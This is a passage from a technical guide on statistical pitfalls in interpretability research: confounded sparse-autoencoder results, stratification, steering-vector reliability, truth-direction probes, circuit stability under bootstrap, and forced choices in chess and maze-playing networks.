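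Lampinen and colleagues warn that a large effect can mislead too, because a strong intervention on one feature can override the others and make that feature look like the only cause. They also point out that researchers usually choose which features to test using methods that favour high variance, so an important low-variance feature may never be tested.

With sparse autoencoders, share of variance and ablation can both be misleading at once. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on ten language models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction carried about 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer, so an autoencoder that reproduced only that direction would explain about 99.9% of the variance. Theirs explained 99.96%, but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

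They also ranked latents by how much ablating each one hurt the language model's predictions. In the five worst-affected models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from different starting weights, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. This happens because several latents jointly reproduce the dominant direction, and their contributions in other directions cancel out. Ablating one latent leaves the others' contributions uncancelled, which damages the predictions even if the ablated latent corresponds to nothing the language model uses.

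Delisle and Tan corrected this by subtracting the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top latents that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

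## Does the feature still dominate within groups of similar inputs?

An ablation effect is an average over the analysis sample. In stratification, the researcher first picks a suspected confounder, a property that may be too common in the sample and may change how much the feature matters. The researcher then groups the inputs by that property and measures the feature's effect in each group.

Consider an invented chess network. Ablating head A lowers the score of the network's preferred move by 0.57 logits on average, and ablating head B lowers it by 0.30. The researcher suspects that the sample has too many tactical positions, in which a player can win material by force. Stratifying takes four steps:

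1. Name the suspected confounder, here whether the position is tactical.
2. Write down the rule for sorting inputs before looking at any effects. The rule should use only the input, for example whether a separate chess engine finds a way to win material. Sorting by the network's own output lets the feature influence the groups, which was the problem with Litman's good and bad moves.
3. Measure the effect of each competing feature in each group.
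4. Average the group effects, weighting each group by its share of the reference distribution.

The last step is a weighted sum:

effect over the reference distribution = Σ π₍g₎ × effect₍g₎

π₍g₎ is the share of the reference distribution in group *g*. The plain sample average is the same sum with π₍g₎ replaced by the group's share of the sample. In the example, tactical positions make up 80% of the sample but 20% of positions in ordinary games.

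| | Effect in tactical positions | Effect in quiet positions | Average with the sample's weights | Average with the reference weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Head B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Head A dominates the sample, but head B matters more in ordinary games. The two averages use the same measurements with different weights. Estimating the weights usually takes little work, because the researcher can sort a random sample of ordinary positions without ablating anything.

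Reweighting makes the average less precise, though. In a sample of 100 positions, the 20 quiet ones would carry 80% of the weight. If effects vary equally within both groups, the corrected average is about as precise as one from 31 positions with the right mix. Reweighting also can't correct for a group that is missing altogether, as positions without forks were from Litman's first sample.

### Reading the pattern

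The group effects can come out in several ways:

- The feature leads in every group. The mix of groups then can't explain its dominance, which is evidence of model bias. However, a confounder that the researcher didn't think of could still explain it. The feature also has to beat its competitors in each group, since an effect above zero isn't dominance.
- The feature matters in one group only. The existence claim stands, and the prevalence claim depends on how common that group is.
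- The effect reverses between groups. The average may then be close to zero even though the feature strongly affects almost every input. A reversal often means that the researcher has misnamed the feature, or that its effect depends on a second property.

Some common summaries of feature importance don't show when a feature's effect reverses between groups. All ten machine-learning developers interviewed for *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) sometimes ranked a model's input features by the average absolute size of each feature's contribution. Some knew that this average underrates rare features with large effects. It also drops the sign of each contribution, so a feature that adds 0.5 in one group and subtracts 0.5 in another gets the same score as one that always adds 0.5.

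Measures based on correlation can also mislead because a pooled correlation can lie outside the range of the group correlations, unlike a pooled ablation effect, which is a weighted average of the group effects. Suppose a feature is more active in endgames, where the network is also more likely to choose king moves. Across all positions, the feature's activity will correlate with king moves, even if the two are unrelated within endgames and within earlier positions.

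Stratification can also hide an important feature. If the groups are defined by the property the feature tracks, the feature barely varies within any group, so its share of the variance there will be close to zero.

### A feature for one sentence order

Researchers often study language models with a name-completion task called indirect object identification. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name Mary. Researchers call this name order ABBA, with B standing for the repeated name. In the BABA order, the repeated name comes first: "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

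*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note on the forum LessWrong, describes a sparse-autoencoder latent that seemed important for this task, and an analysis of its causal effect over all the sentences supported that view. The latent's activations then showed that it was involved only in the BABA sentences.

If half the sentences are BABA, a pooled effect of 0.5 could mean an effect of 0.5 on every sentence, or 1.0 on the BABA sentences and 0 on the others. The activations were enough to distinguish these cases. An inactive latent adds nothing to the reconstruction, so setting it to zero has no effect.

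The latent may still be part of how the model solves the task. *Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis* reports that the model tracks whether each name comes before or after the word "and". The repeated name comes before "and" in BABA sentences and after it in ABBA sentences. A latent for "the repeated name came before 'and'" would therefore be active only in BABA sentences, and another latent could do the same job in ABBA sentences. The note also offers a guess, not rigorously tested, that the circuit was not a product of spurious factors. It would still be a mistake to call the latent a general feature for the task. Research on look-ahead in a chess network similarly found a head that matters in one class of puzzle.

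### Steering vectors that push some inputs the wrong way

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested the method on 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. Each question had two answers, one of which showed the target behaviour. The researchers recorded the activations for both answers, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences over the dataset to get the vector. They then added the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its normal size, and measured how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose as the strength increased.

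On every dataset, some inputs moved the wrong way, and on several, almost half did. An average can easily hide this. If 55% of inputs shift by +1 logit and 45% shift by −0.6, the average shift is +0.28, which makes the vector appear to have a modest effect on every input. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* shows this in a dataset about belief in gun rights, where the average rises smoothly as the vector gets stronger while a significant fraction of the individual examples move in the opposite direction.

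Tan and colleagues looked for a confounder in the format of the questions. The target answer could be option A or option B, and in some datasets it could also be "Yes" or "No". They had balanced these options when building the vectors, so that a vector would not simply represent the letter A. The effect of steering still differed between the groups. In one dataset about accepting correction, for example, the models were easier to steer when the target answer was B, and in one about self-awareness, when it was A.

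Balancing gives each group the same weight in the average, but it doesn't make the effects in the groups equal, so only separate results for each group show how the effects differ. In many datasets, though, most of the variation between inputs remained after the researchers accounted for the answer format.

Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean the same order). But this correlation could also come from the models, because two language models trained on similar text might both represent the same behaviours clearly and the same ones poorly.

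### Truth directions and negation

Researchers have trained many probes to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. Each probe defines a "truth direction", along which true statements score higher than false ones. Probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", often fail on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

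Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They collected statements on six topics, added a negated version of each, and recorded the activations of LLaMA3-8B at the end of every statement. They then approximated each activation as

activation ≈ topic average + *τ*·*t*₍G₎ + *τ*·*p*·*t*₍P₎

Here *τ* is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction *t*₍G₎ points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction *t*₍P₎ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

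In a sample of affirmative statements, *p* is always +1, so *τ* and *τp* are identical. The two directions are then perfectly correlated, and no number of additional affirmative statements can separate them. A probe trained on such a sample will find something close to their sum, *t*₍G₎ + *t*₍P₎. In negated statements, the difference between true and false lies along *t*₍G₎ − *t*₍P₎. How well the probe works there depends on the product of the two:

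(*t*₍G₎ + *t*₍P₎) · (*t*₍G₎ − *t*₍P₎) = |*t*₍G₎|² − |*t*₍P₎|²

The probe works on negated statements if the general direction is longer than the polarity-sensitive direction, fails if the two are equally long, and gives reversed answers if the general direction is shorter.

Bürger and colleagues scored each direction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the order is fully reversed. The general direction scored 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements together. The polarity-sensitive direction scored close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. Those two scores average about 0.5, the same as a direction unrelated to truth, even though this direction separates true from false statements almost perfectly within each group.

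The affirmative sample also made one direction look dominant. After the researchers removed differences between topics and averaged out variation unrelated to truth, the first principal component of the affirmative statements explained about 60% of the remaining variance, and the others explained far less. Adding negated statements revealed a second important component. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" did not reveal a third. The 60% figure applies only to the processed data. In the raw activations, the same two components accounted for about 10% of the variance.

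Later tests show that the result depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The results fit the formula well:

| Layer | Truth-related variance along the general direction | Truth-related variance along the polarity-sensitive direction | Affirmative probe on negated statements |
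|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 10% | about 38% | reversed, AUROC near 0 |
| 12 | about 33% | about 33% | in transition |
| Middle layers | takes over | declines | works well |

Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12, so their finding of two comparable directions seems to describe one stage in the model's processing. Poulis and colleagues also found that directions learned from simple facts about cities failed on harder statements, such as those about how many of five listed cities are in Germany. So a direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements may still be specific to simple facts.

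The choice of model matters too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on affirmative statements in eight Llama models and tested them on negated ones. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the 70B model's instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues attribute the trend to the models' general capability. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and a direction unrelated to truth would pass that test on about half the topics, so four out of six is weak evidence. They also tested only one layer per model, and results from Poulis and colleagues suggest that another layer might have given a different score.

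In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared what probes can read from models' activations with the models' own answers, on statements with and without negation. The probes identified the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several models without chat training did not use this information in their answers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that models can have both general and domain-specific truth directions, and that the specific ones were better for changing the model's behaviour. It suggests that a general direction may be a sum of specific ones, in which case it could be useful for detecting falsehoods without driving the output.

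### How many inputs each group needs

Splitting a sample leaves fewer inputs in each group, which makes random error larger. Suppose an ablation changes the network's choice on a fraction *p* of *n* independent inputs. The 95% interval is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At a rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±18 percentage points with 30 inputs, ±10 with 100 and ±5 with 400. Halving the margin requires four times as many inputs.

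The difference between two groups is harder to measure precisely than the rate in each group. If the ablation changes the choice on 15 of 30 tactical positions and 9 of 30 quiet ones, the difference is 20 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to 44. With 400 positions in each group and the same rates, it would run from about 13 to 27. Finding a clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another is not enough to show that the effects differ.

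The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent. Laubrock's study included a set of 300 chat messages, some by people and some by language models, but they came from only 61 sources, and many were versions of the same message. He therefore treated each source, with all its versions, as a single unit when estimating error. Chess positions from the same game need similar treatment, because twenty consecutive positions may be little more informative than one.

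### Do the results survive resampling?

When no simple formula applies, researchers can estimate random error with the bootstrap. They draw inputs at random from the original sample, putting each one back before drawing the next, until they have a new sample of the same size. They repeat the whole analysis on many such samples and see how much the result changes.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for circuits, small sets of connections in a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three language tasks, including name completion. For each pair of circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in either. They also measured circuit error, the fraction of inputs on which the circuit's answer differed from the full network's.

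| How the researchers varied the data | Average overlap between circuits | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of 25 connections each share about 18 of them at an overlap of 0.561, and about 22 at 0.79. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and the average here is far below that.

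New datasets changed the circuits less than bootstrap samples did, which is surprising because new datasets also bring random variation. The bootstrap figure may therefore overstate how much a circuit would change with fresh data. The paraphrasing row is not fully comparable either, because it leaves out one of the three tasks.

Part of the instability comes from the network itself. In GPT-2 small, the effect of a typical connection varied between inputs with a standard deviation of about half its average. This variation alone would not make averages very unreliable, since the standard error over 100 independent inputs would be only 5% of the average. But most of the circuits came from a faster approximation, for which the standard deviation was often larger than the average. Small changes in the averages then cause large changes in the chosen circuit, because connections near the cutoff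 drop in and out. Changing the settings on one task also produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.086.

A dominant component may exist even when circuits overlap little, because the overlap measure counts every connection equally. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a stable core might exist while less important connections change. To test dominance, a researcher can rank the features again in each bootstrap sample and report how often the same feature comes first.

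Like a larger sample, resampling does nothing about sampling bias, since every bootstrap sample drawn from knight forks consists entirely of knight forks.

### Can a researcher always find a convenient group?

With enough ways to divide the inputs, some group will fit almost any hypothesis. Ten yes/no properties define 59,048 possible subgroups, because a subgroup can require each property, exclude it or ignore it. Researchers who want to show that a feature dominates and critics who doubt it can both search for a subgroup that supports their view.

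*Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (Chang, Fishman and Neel, 2023) presents an algorithm that searches for subgroups in which an input feature matters much more, or much less, than in the data as a whole. It found subgroups with large differences for every combination of four datasets and four measures of importance. In a model that predicts reoffending, for example, the number of previous offences mattered substantially more for a group that made up about 9% of the training data, largely Native American and African American men. The differences also appeared in data that the algorithm had not searched, so they were not just chance. Real differences between groups are apparently common, and finding one somewhere is weak evidence about what usually drives a model.

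The simplest protection is to choose the groups in advance, for a reason that doesn't depend on the results. Answer format was a natural choice for Tan and colleagues because it was part of every question. Sentence order was also part of the design of the name-completion task, but the researchers noticed its importance only after looking at the activations. In such a case, researchers can test the grouping independently on new sentences. The note warns against testing many explanations until one works and against removing inputs until the rest agree, since both resemble *p*-hacking (trying analyses until one looks statistically significant).

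A researcher who has to search for groups should search one part of the data, then test the chosen group once on held-out data to check whether the finding is real. Suppose an ablation changes the network's choice half the time in every one of 20 groups, and the researcher tests 30 inputs in each. The highest of the 20 measured rates will be about 67% on average, purely by chance, but the expected rate on new inputs from that group is still 50%.

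Testing several groups also requires a stricter threshold. With 20 independent tests and a 5% false-positive rate for each, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test here gets a 0.25% threshold and the overall chance stays at or below 5%. At a rate of 50%, the interval then widens from ±5 points to about ±8 for a group of 400, and from ±18 to about ±28 for a group of 30. The number of tests has to include those from every grouping the researcher tried, even groupings left out of the published results.

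## Does the feature still matter when the network had a choice?

Suppose an agent moves through mazes with blue and green keys, and it goes for the blue key in 80% of 1,000 recorded states. The agent seems to prefer blue, and an internal feature that tracks the blue key will probably look dominant. Sorting the states by which keys the agent could reach gives a different result.

| Keys within reach | States | States in which the agent went for blue | Share |
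|---|---|---|---|
| Blue only | 600 | 600 | 100% |
| Blue and green | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| All states | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

When the agent had a choice, it went for each key equally often. The other 600 states reflect only the layout of the mazes. Another 1,000 states like them would raise blue's overall share to 90% without any change in the agent.

Forced states can also hide a preference. If the agent had been able to reach only green in the 600 states, and had chosen blue in 90% of the others, blue's overall share would have been 36%.

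Sorting states this way is a form of stratification, with the available options as the suspected confounder. But here the states where the network had no choice can't provide evidence about its preference, however many there are.

### Why a forced output carries no information

Economists use a standard formula for choices from a limited set of options. The economist McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, applies it to people choosing a home and credits it to Luce, who proposed it as a theory of psychological choice. The probability of choosing option *i* from the available set *C* is

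P(*i* | *C*) = exp(*u*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*u*ⱼ), summed over every option *j* in *C*

Here *u* is a score for each option. If *C* contains only one option, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the probability is 1 whatever the score. Forced states like this therefore fit every hypothesis about preference equally well.

With two options, the odds of blue against green are exp(*u*₍blue₎ − *u*₍green₎). In the 400 states with a choice, the odds were 1 to 1, so the scores were equal. A researcher who treated all 1,000 states as choices between two keys would get odds of 4 to 1 and a score difference of about 1.39.

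In a network that ends in a softmax over the available outputs, the scores are the logits, so the formula describes exactly how the network calculates probabilities. This affects how researchers should measure the effect of ablation. In a chess position with one legal move, ablating a head may lower that move's logit by several units, but the network still has to play the move. A sample with many such positions could give the head a large average effect even though it rarely changes a decision. A safer test uses positions with at least two legal moves and measures how ablation changes the gap between those moves' logits.

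The formula also implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. The statistician Rodríguez gives a classic counterexample, in which people can travel by train, red bus or blue bus. Suppose half take the train and a quarter take each bus. If the blue bus stops running, the formula keeps the odds of train against red bus at 2 to 1, so the train's share would rise to 67%. In reality, most of the blue bus's passengers would switch to the red bus, and the train's share would stay near 50%.

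Networks can break this rule too. The softmax guarantees the rule within a single state, but the logits can change from one state to the next. A maze agent takes the whole maze as input, so its score for the blue key may depend on whether a green key is present. Choices between two options may therefore not predict choices among four.

### Comparing use with availability

Ecologists have a similar problem when they study what animals eat. A bird may eat mostly one kind of insect because it prefers that kind or because there is little else around. The simplest remedy is to divide how often the animal uses each option by how often that option is available. In *Analyzing Foraging and Habitat Use Through Selection Functions*, McDonald, Manly and Raley (1990) use the lengths of insects eaten by tree swallows to illustrate an index of this kind, which Manly had developed earlier. The table shows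 five of the ten lengths.

| Insect length | Number in sample of available insects | Number in sample of eaten insects | Eaten divided by available | Index relative to 10 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 216 | 44 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 3 mm | 765 | 208 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 5 mm | 676 | 493 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 7 mm | 132 | 208 | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| 10 mm | 34 | 56 | 1.65 | 1.00 |

The swallows ate almost nine times as many 5 mm insects as 10 mm ones, but a given 10 mm insect was more than twice as likely to be eaten. The ratios can exceed 1 because the two samples are separate, so they are meaningful only when compared between lengths. McDonald and colleagues approximated the counts from published figures and warn that the counts for the longest insects are not very precise.

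If a researcher decides that 1 mm insects were never a realistic option and drops them, the other values of the relative index, in the last column, stay the same. Johnson (1980), in *The comparison of usage and availability measurements for evaluating resource preference*, proposed a different method, based on ranks, partly so that results would be comparable with or without a questionable option. Network studies have many such options. For example, most chess positions allow moves that no competent player would consider, and a measure of preference shouldn't depend heavily on whether the researcher counts them.

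The index fails, however, when the available options vary between choices. In the invented maze example, the agent took blue in 800 of the 1,000 states where blue was available and green in 200 of the 400 where green was available. The ratios are 0.8 and 0.5, so blue looks 1.6 times as attractive, even though the agent chose each color equally often when both were available. McDonald and colleagues assume that the animal has access to every available item, but in the 600 forced states the agent had access only to blue. The choice formula avoids the problem because it treats each state's options separately. The textbook *Resource Selection by Animals* (2002) has a chapter on such choice models for cases where availability changes.

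Even when the shares are correct, a researcher can't tell from choices alone whether a network is drawn to blue or avoids everything else. Aebischer et al. point out that because shares must add up to one, avoiding one type of habitat almost always makes an animal appear to prefer the others. The choice formula has the same limit, since adding 5 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

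### A chess network and a king in check

An informal study of a transformer trained to predict chess moves shows how forced moves can affect the largest component in an analysis. The network represents each piece with a token, a list of 128 numbers that its layers update. To find out whether the network represented king safety, the researcher looked for the positions with the most extreme values on the principal component of the king's token in the final block. In all of them, queens or rooks had the king in check.

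The king had to move in these positions, so the researcher wasn't surprised that its token was highly active. The pattern looks like a king-safety feature, but by itself it didn't show that the network represented any subtler concept.

A check doesn't always force the king to move, because the player can often capture the attacking piece or block its path. Sorting positions by whether the king is in check would therefore put some positions with a real choice into the forced group. Even when the king must move, it may have several squares to go to. Whether such a position counts as forced depends on whether the question is which piece moves or where it goes.

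Eight months later, the researcher tried changing the king's token. In positions where the network had given king moves a probability above 10%, dividing the token by 10 usually reduced it to below 1%. Dividing by 100 reduced it further, and setting the token to zero made little additional difference. There were three kinds of exception:

- The king was in check and had to move.
- The king was the player's only remaining piece.
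- Castling was a very natural move.

In the first two cases, the player's only legal moves were king moves. Castling is different because it moves the king and a rook together. Its probability often fell by no more than about half and stayed above 20 or 30%. The researcher suggested that the unmodified rook token accounts for the remaining probability. Reducing both tokens at once would test this.

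The experiment is good evidence that the king's token affects whether the king moves, even when other moves are available. The probability of a king move fell from above 10% to below 1%, so other moves must have become more likely. But the researcher changed the whole token, so the result is only weak evidence about the principal component in particular.

The researcher also examined single dimensions of the token, again using the positions with the most extreme values. Many dimensions matched a specific kind of check. For example, the first dimension was highest when a queen gave check diagonally from the upper left. Others matched situations that did not force the king to move, such as a king tucked away on h2 or an enemy knight that could give check on its next move. So the token contains more than a signal that the king must move. Each pattern appeared in most, but not all, of the top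 positions for its dimension.

The strongest activations also tended to occur when few pieces were on the board. The researcher attributed this to such positions having fewer prominent details. Another possibility is that the network had less choice in these positions, even without a check, because fewer pieces usually means fewer moves that don't involve the king.

The researcher did not repeat the component analysis without the forced positions. To do so, one would keep only positions with at least one legal king move and one legal move by another piece, then calculate the principal component again. The new extremes could help decide between several explanations:

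- If they show exposed kings that are not in check, the component probably tracks something like king safety.
- If they still show checks, but ones that a block or capture could answer, the component may track check itself.
- If they have nothing to do with danger to the king, the forced positions probably produced the original pattern.

It would also help to measure how closely the new component aligns with the old one, and how much of the variance each explains in the restricted sample. If the direction stayed the same but explained much less of the variance, the network would still represent the property, but the property would no longer dominate.

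### A maze agent that takes the blue key first

Another group of researchers did test a network's preference after removing the constraint. They trained an agent on Heist, a video game in which the player moves through a maze to reach a gem. Up to three coloured locks block the way, and the player has to collect the blue key first, then the green, then the red. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, and mastered the game after about 800 million steps in randomly generated levels.

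In a level with all three locks, the agent has to take the blue key first, so counting how often it does so would reveal nothing about its preference. The researchers therefore built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and put the three keys and the gem at the ends of the four arms. The agent could go straight to any of them, yet it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

If the agent had chosen at random among the targets, blue's share would have been 25%, so its ratio of use to availability is about 3.7. The preference therefore remains in states with alternatives, and forced states in the analysis sample can't explain it. It is also inefficient, since the agent could have gone straight to the gem. The order of keys in training is a likely explanation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that goals agents learn early in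 training can persist and influence later ones.

Distance is unlikely to explain the 93%, because each target's position within its arm varied. But if blue was always in the same arm, a preference for blue would look the same as a preference for one direction. Shuffling the targets between the arms and measuring the baseline again would separate the two.

We can't tell from the agent's behaviour which internal feature produces the preference. To investigate, the researchers recorded a single run through a T-shaped maze with one target. At each step, they also recorded the network's activity with each of the other three targets substituted for the original. The network is built from convolutional layers, and each channel in a layer produces a grid of activations laid out like the image of the maze.

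The same channels were active for all four targets, at different levels, and no separate blue channel stood out. As the agent moved, the average activity in a channel rose and fell almost identically whichever target was present, with correlations of 0.956 in the third layer studied and 0.931 in the fourth. Some of this similarity comes from the test itself, because the maze and the agent's path were the same in all four recordings. The differences in level are more informative, since only the target changed. However, the maze held only one target at a time, so the experiment shows how the network represents a target but not why the agent chooses blue when there are several.

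The researchers then returned to the cross maze and added one number to every activation in a layer. They tried many different numbers and measured which target the agent took first.

| Layer | Number added | Target | How often the agent took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| conv4a (latest of the three) | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| conv2a (earlier) | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
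| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12% |
| conv1a (first) | not stated | Gem | 50% |

A single number was enough to replace the strong preference for blue with an equally strong one for green, and the agent could still find its way around. But the red key required a negative number in one layer and a positive number in another, and the researchers say it is hard to predict which values will work. The best values from a large search also tend to look somewhat better than they would in a repeat test.

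In ordinary play, the researchers saw strongly negative activations in areas the agent still had to visit, and these rose towards zero as it collected each target. In one channel of conv4a, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of a level to −0.8 near the end. They suggest that adding a positive number may therefore imitate a later stage of the game, when blue is already gone and green is next. This fits the result for green, but they are unsure why a negative number leads the agent to red.

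They tested the explanation by setting activations to zero in three arms of the cross. The agent went to the fourth arm every time, even though nothing blocked the others. When they shuffled the targets between the arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed areas, whichever target was there. Changing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect every time.

The researchers describe the negative values both as marking places worth visiting and as suppressing future targets. If they only suppressed targets, removing them should have made those arms more attractive. The agent avoided the arms instead, which favours the first description.

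The experiment doesn't explain the preference for blue, though. With three arms zeroed, the agent effectively had one option left. In the choice formula, removing an option has the same effect as giving it an extremely low score, so the experiment can't measure the scores of the four targets. Zeroing only the blue arm would be more informative, because the agent would still have to choose between green, red and the gem.

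The study is also limited because the researchers tested one game and one small network, mostly at a single point in its training. The pattern of negative activations appeared at other points too, but the roles of individual channels drifted. Adding numbers to a whole layer also puts the network into states it does not normally enter. When the researchers changed a single channel at one location, most of the values that redirected the agent were beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. Setting activations to zero keeps them within the normal range, so it is stronger evidence about how the network usually works. None of these problems affects the 93% baseline, which required no change to the network's activity.

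### What counts as an alternative?

In the cross maze, it was easy to see which targets the agent could reach. In most tasks the researcher has to decide what counts as an alternative, and there are at least three ways to do it.

The simplest way to decide whether the network had a choice is to count the outputs that the rules allow, such as legal chess moves. This standard doesn't depend on the network, and anyone can check it. But it often counts too many options. If the opponent has just captured a player's queen and only one move recaptures, the player may have 30 legal moves but only one sensible one. A network that always recaptures in such positions isn't necessarily biased towards captures.

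A stricter standard requires an outside evaluator to rate at least two options as nearly equal. For chess, the researcher could use a strong engine and keep positions in which its two best moves differ by less than a fifth of a pawn. Puzzles with two winning lines also meet this standard. If the network consistently picks one kind of move from such pairs, move quality is unlikely to be the reason.

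The evaluator has to match the network's task. Maia-3 predicts what people of a given skill level will play, and an engine can rate two moves as equal even when beginners play one much more often. It would be better to treat moves as equal when people at that level played them about equally often.

The cross maze doesn't meet the stricter standard, because the gem was worth more than a key with no lock to open. But the inequality strengthens the conclusion here. The agent chose the blue key over the gem, so the key's value can't explain the choice.

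The third approach uses the network's own uncertainty. A researcher might keep only states in which the network gives its top two options similar probabilities, on the assumption that these were real choices. This needs no outside evaluator, but it selects states by the outcome the researcher is trying to explain.

Suppose a feature is active in 80% of states and adds 3 to blue's logit, while blue and green are otherwise equal. The network chooses blue about 95% of the time when the feature is active and 50% of the time when it isn't. A filter that keeps only states where blue's probability is between 40% and 60% removes every state where the feature is active. In the remaining sample, the network appears to have no preference and ablating the feature has no effect, so the filter hides the network's real bias toward blue.

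An uncertainty filter, like a filter for correct answers, can create correlations. If one feature adds 3 to blue's logit and an independent feature subtracts 3, the network is uncertain only when both are active or both are inactive, so in the filtered sample they always occur together.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues also selected on the output in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, where they kept only puzzles that their network could solve. The study of the king's token similarly tested positions where king moves had a probability above 10%. This threshold is a reasonable way to find positions where the probability has room to fall, but the typical size of the fall applies only to those positions.

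If no outside evaluator exists, a researcher can measure uncertainty with a second, separately trained network. The feature under study then has no direct influence on which states enter the sample. But two networks trained on the same data may share preferences, in which case the filter will still remove many of the states that matter.

### Bias in the list of alternatives

The researcher can also introduce selection when listing the options in each state. Chess positions often have dozens of legal moves, so a researcher may compare the chosen move with only a few of the others. Suppose a network chooses at random among 4 captures and 30 quiet moves, and the researcher records the chosen move and, for comparison, one random move of the other type. Every comparison then has one capture and one quiet move, but the network chooses the capture in only 4 out of 34 cases, or 12%, so it appears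 strongly biased toward quiet moves.

This happens because the list depends on the choice. A particular capture and a particular quiet move had a 1 in 30 chance of being paired if the network chose the capture, but a 1 in 4 chance if it chose the quiet move. McFadden corrects for this by adding to each option's score the logarithm of the probability that the researcher would have drawn the same list if that option had been chosen. With log(1/30) added for the capture and log(1/4) for the quiet move, equal original scores predict the observed 12%, so the false preference disappears. Drawing the comparison move at random from all the other legal moves would have avoided the problem, because either choice would then be equally likely to produce the same pair.

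### A smaller population

Even a good restriction narrows the result to the states it keeps. In the invented maze example, the finding that the agent has no preference applies to the 40% of states in which it could reach both keys. A claim about how much a preference affects all of the agent's behaviour must also account for how often it had a choice. If a network strongly preferred one option but had a choice in only 2% of ordinary states, the preference could affect at most 2% of its decisions in those ordinary states.

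For the Heist agent, that share may be close to zero. Whenever the locks force the order of the keys, its preference for blue doesn't affect which key it takes first. The 93% is good evidence of what the agent does in a particular maze without locks, and it could help predict behaviour in other unusual mazes, but it doesn't measure how often the preference matters in ordinary play.

States with alternatives can also differ from the rest in ways that affect the feature. In chess, positions with several equally good moves tend to be quiet, so restricting a sample to them removes many tactical positions. The knight forks in Litman's sample were usually the best move. Requiring an equally good alternative would leave only the forks that win little and those in positions where another move wins just as much. Head 5 might have a smaller effect in these positions even if the network relies on it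 heavily in ordinary forks.

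## What changes when only the feature is swapped?

Stratification and restriction compare separate inputs, which may differ in ways the researcher hasn't thought of. A swap test compares an input with a copy in which only the feature has a new value. If the output changes, the cause must be the feature or something that changed with it. Researchers can make the swap in the input, for example by exchanging two answers to a question, or inside the network, by replacing some of its activity.

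### Exchanging two answers

Suppose a language model chooses between two answers, X and Y, one in slot 1 and the other in slot 2. Suppose also that an answer's score is the sum of a content score, *c*, for what the answer says, and a bonus, *s*, for the slot it is in. With X first, the score in slot 1 minus the score in slot 2 is

*D*₁ = (*c*₍X₎ + *s*₁) − (*c*₍Y₎ + *s*₂) = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) + (*c*₍X₎ − *c*₍Y₎)

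With Y first, it is

*D*₂ = (*c*₍Y₎ + *s*₁) − (*c*₍X₎ + *s*₂) = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) − (*c*₍X₎ − *c*₍Y₎)

The slot bias, *s*₁ − *s*₂, is the same in both orders, while the content difference changes sign. Adding the two lines therefore removes the content, and subtracting them removes the slot:

slot bias = (*D*₁ + *D*₂) / 2

content effect = (*D*₁ − *D*₂) / 2

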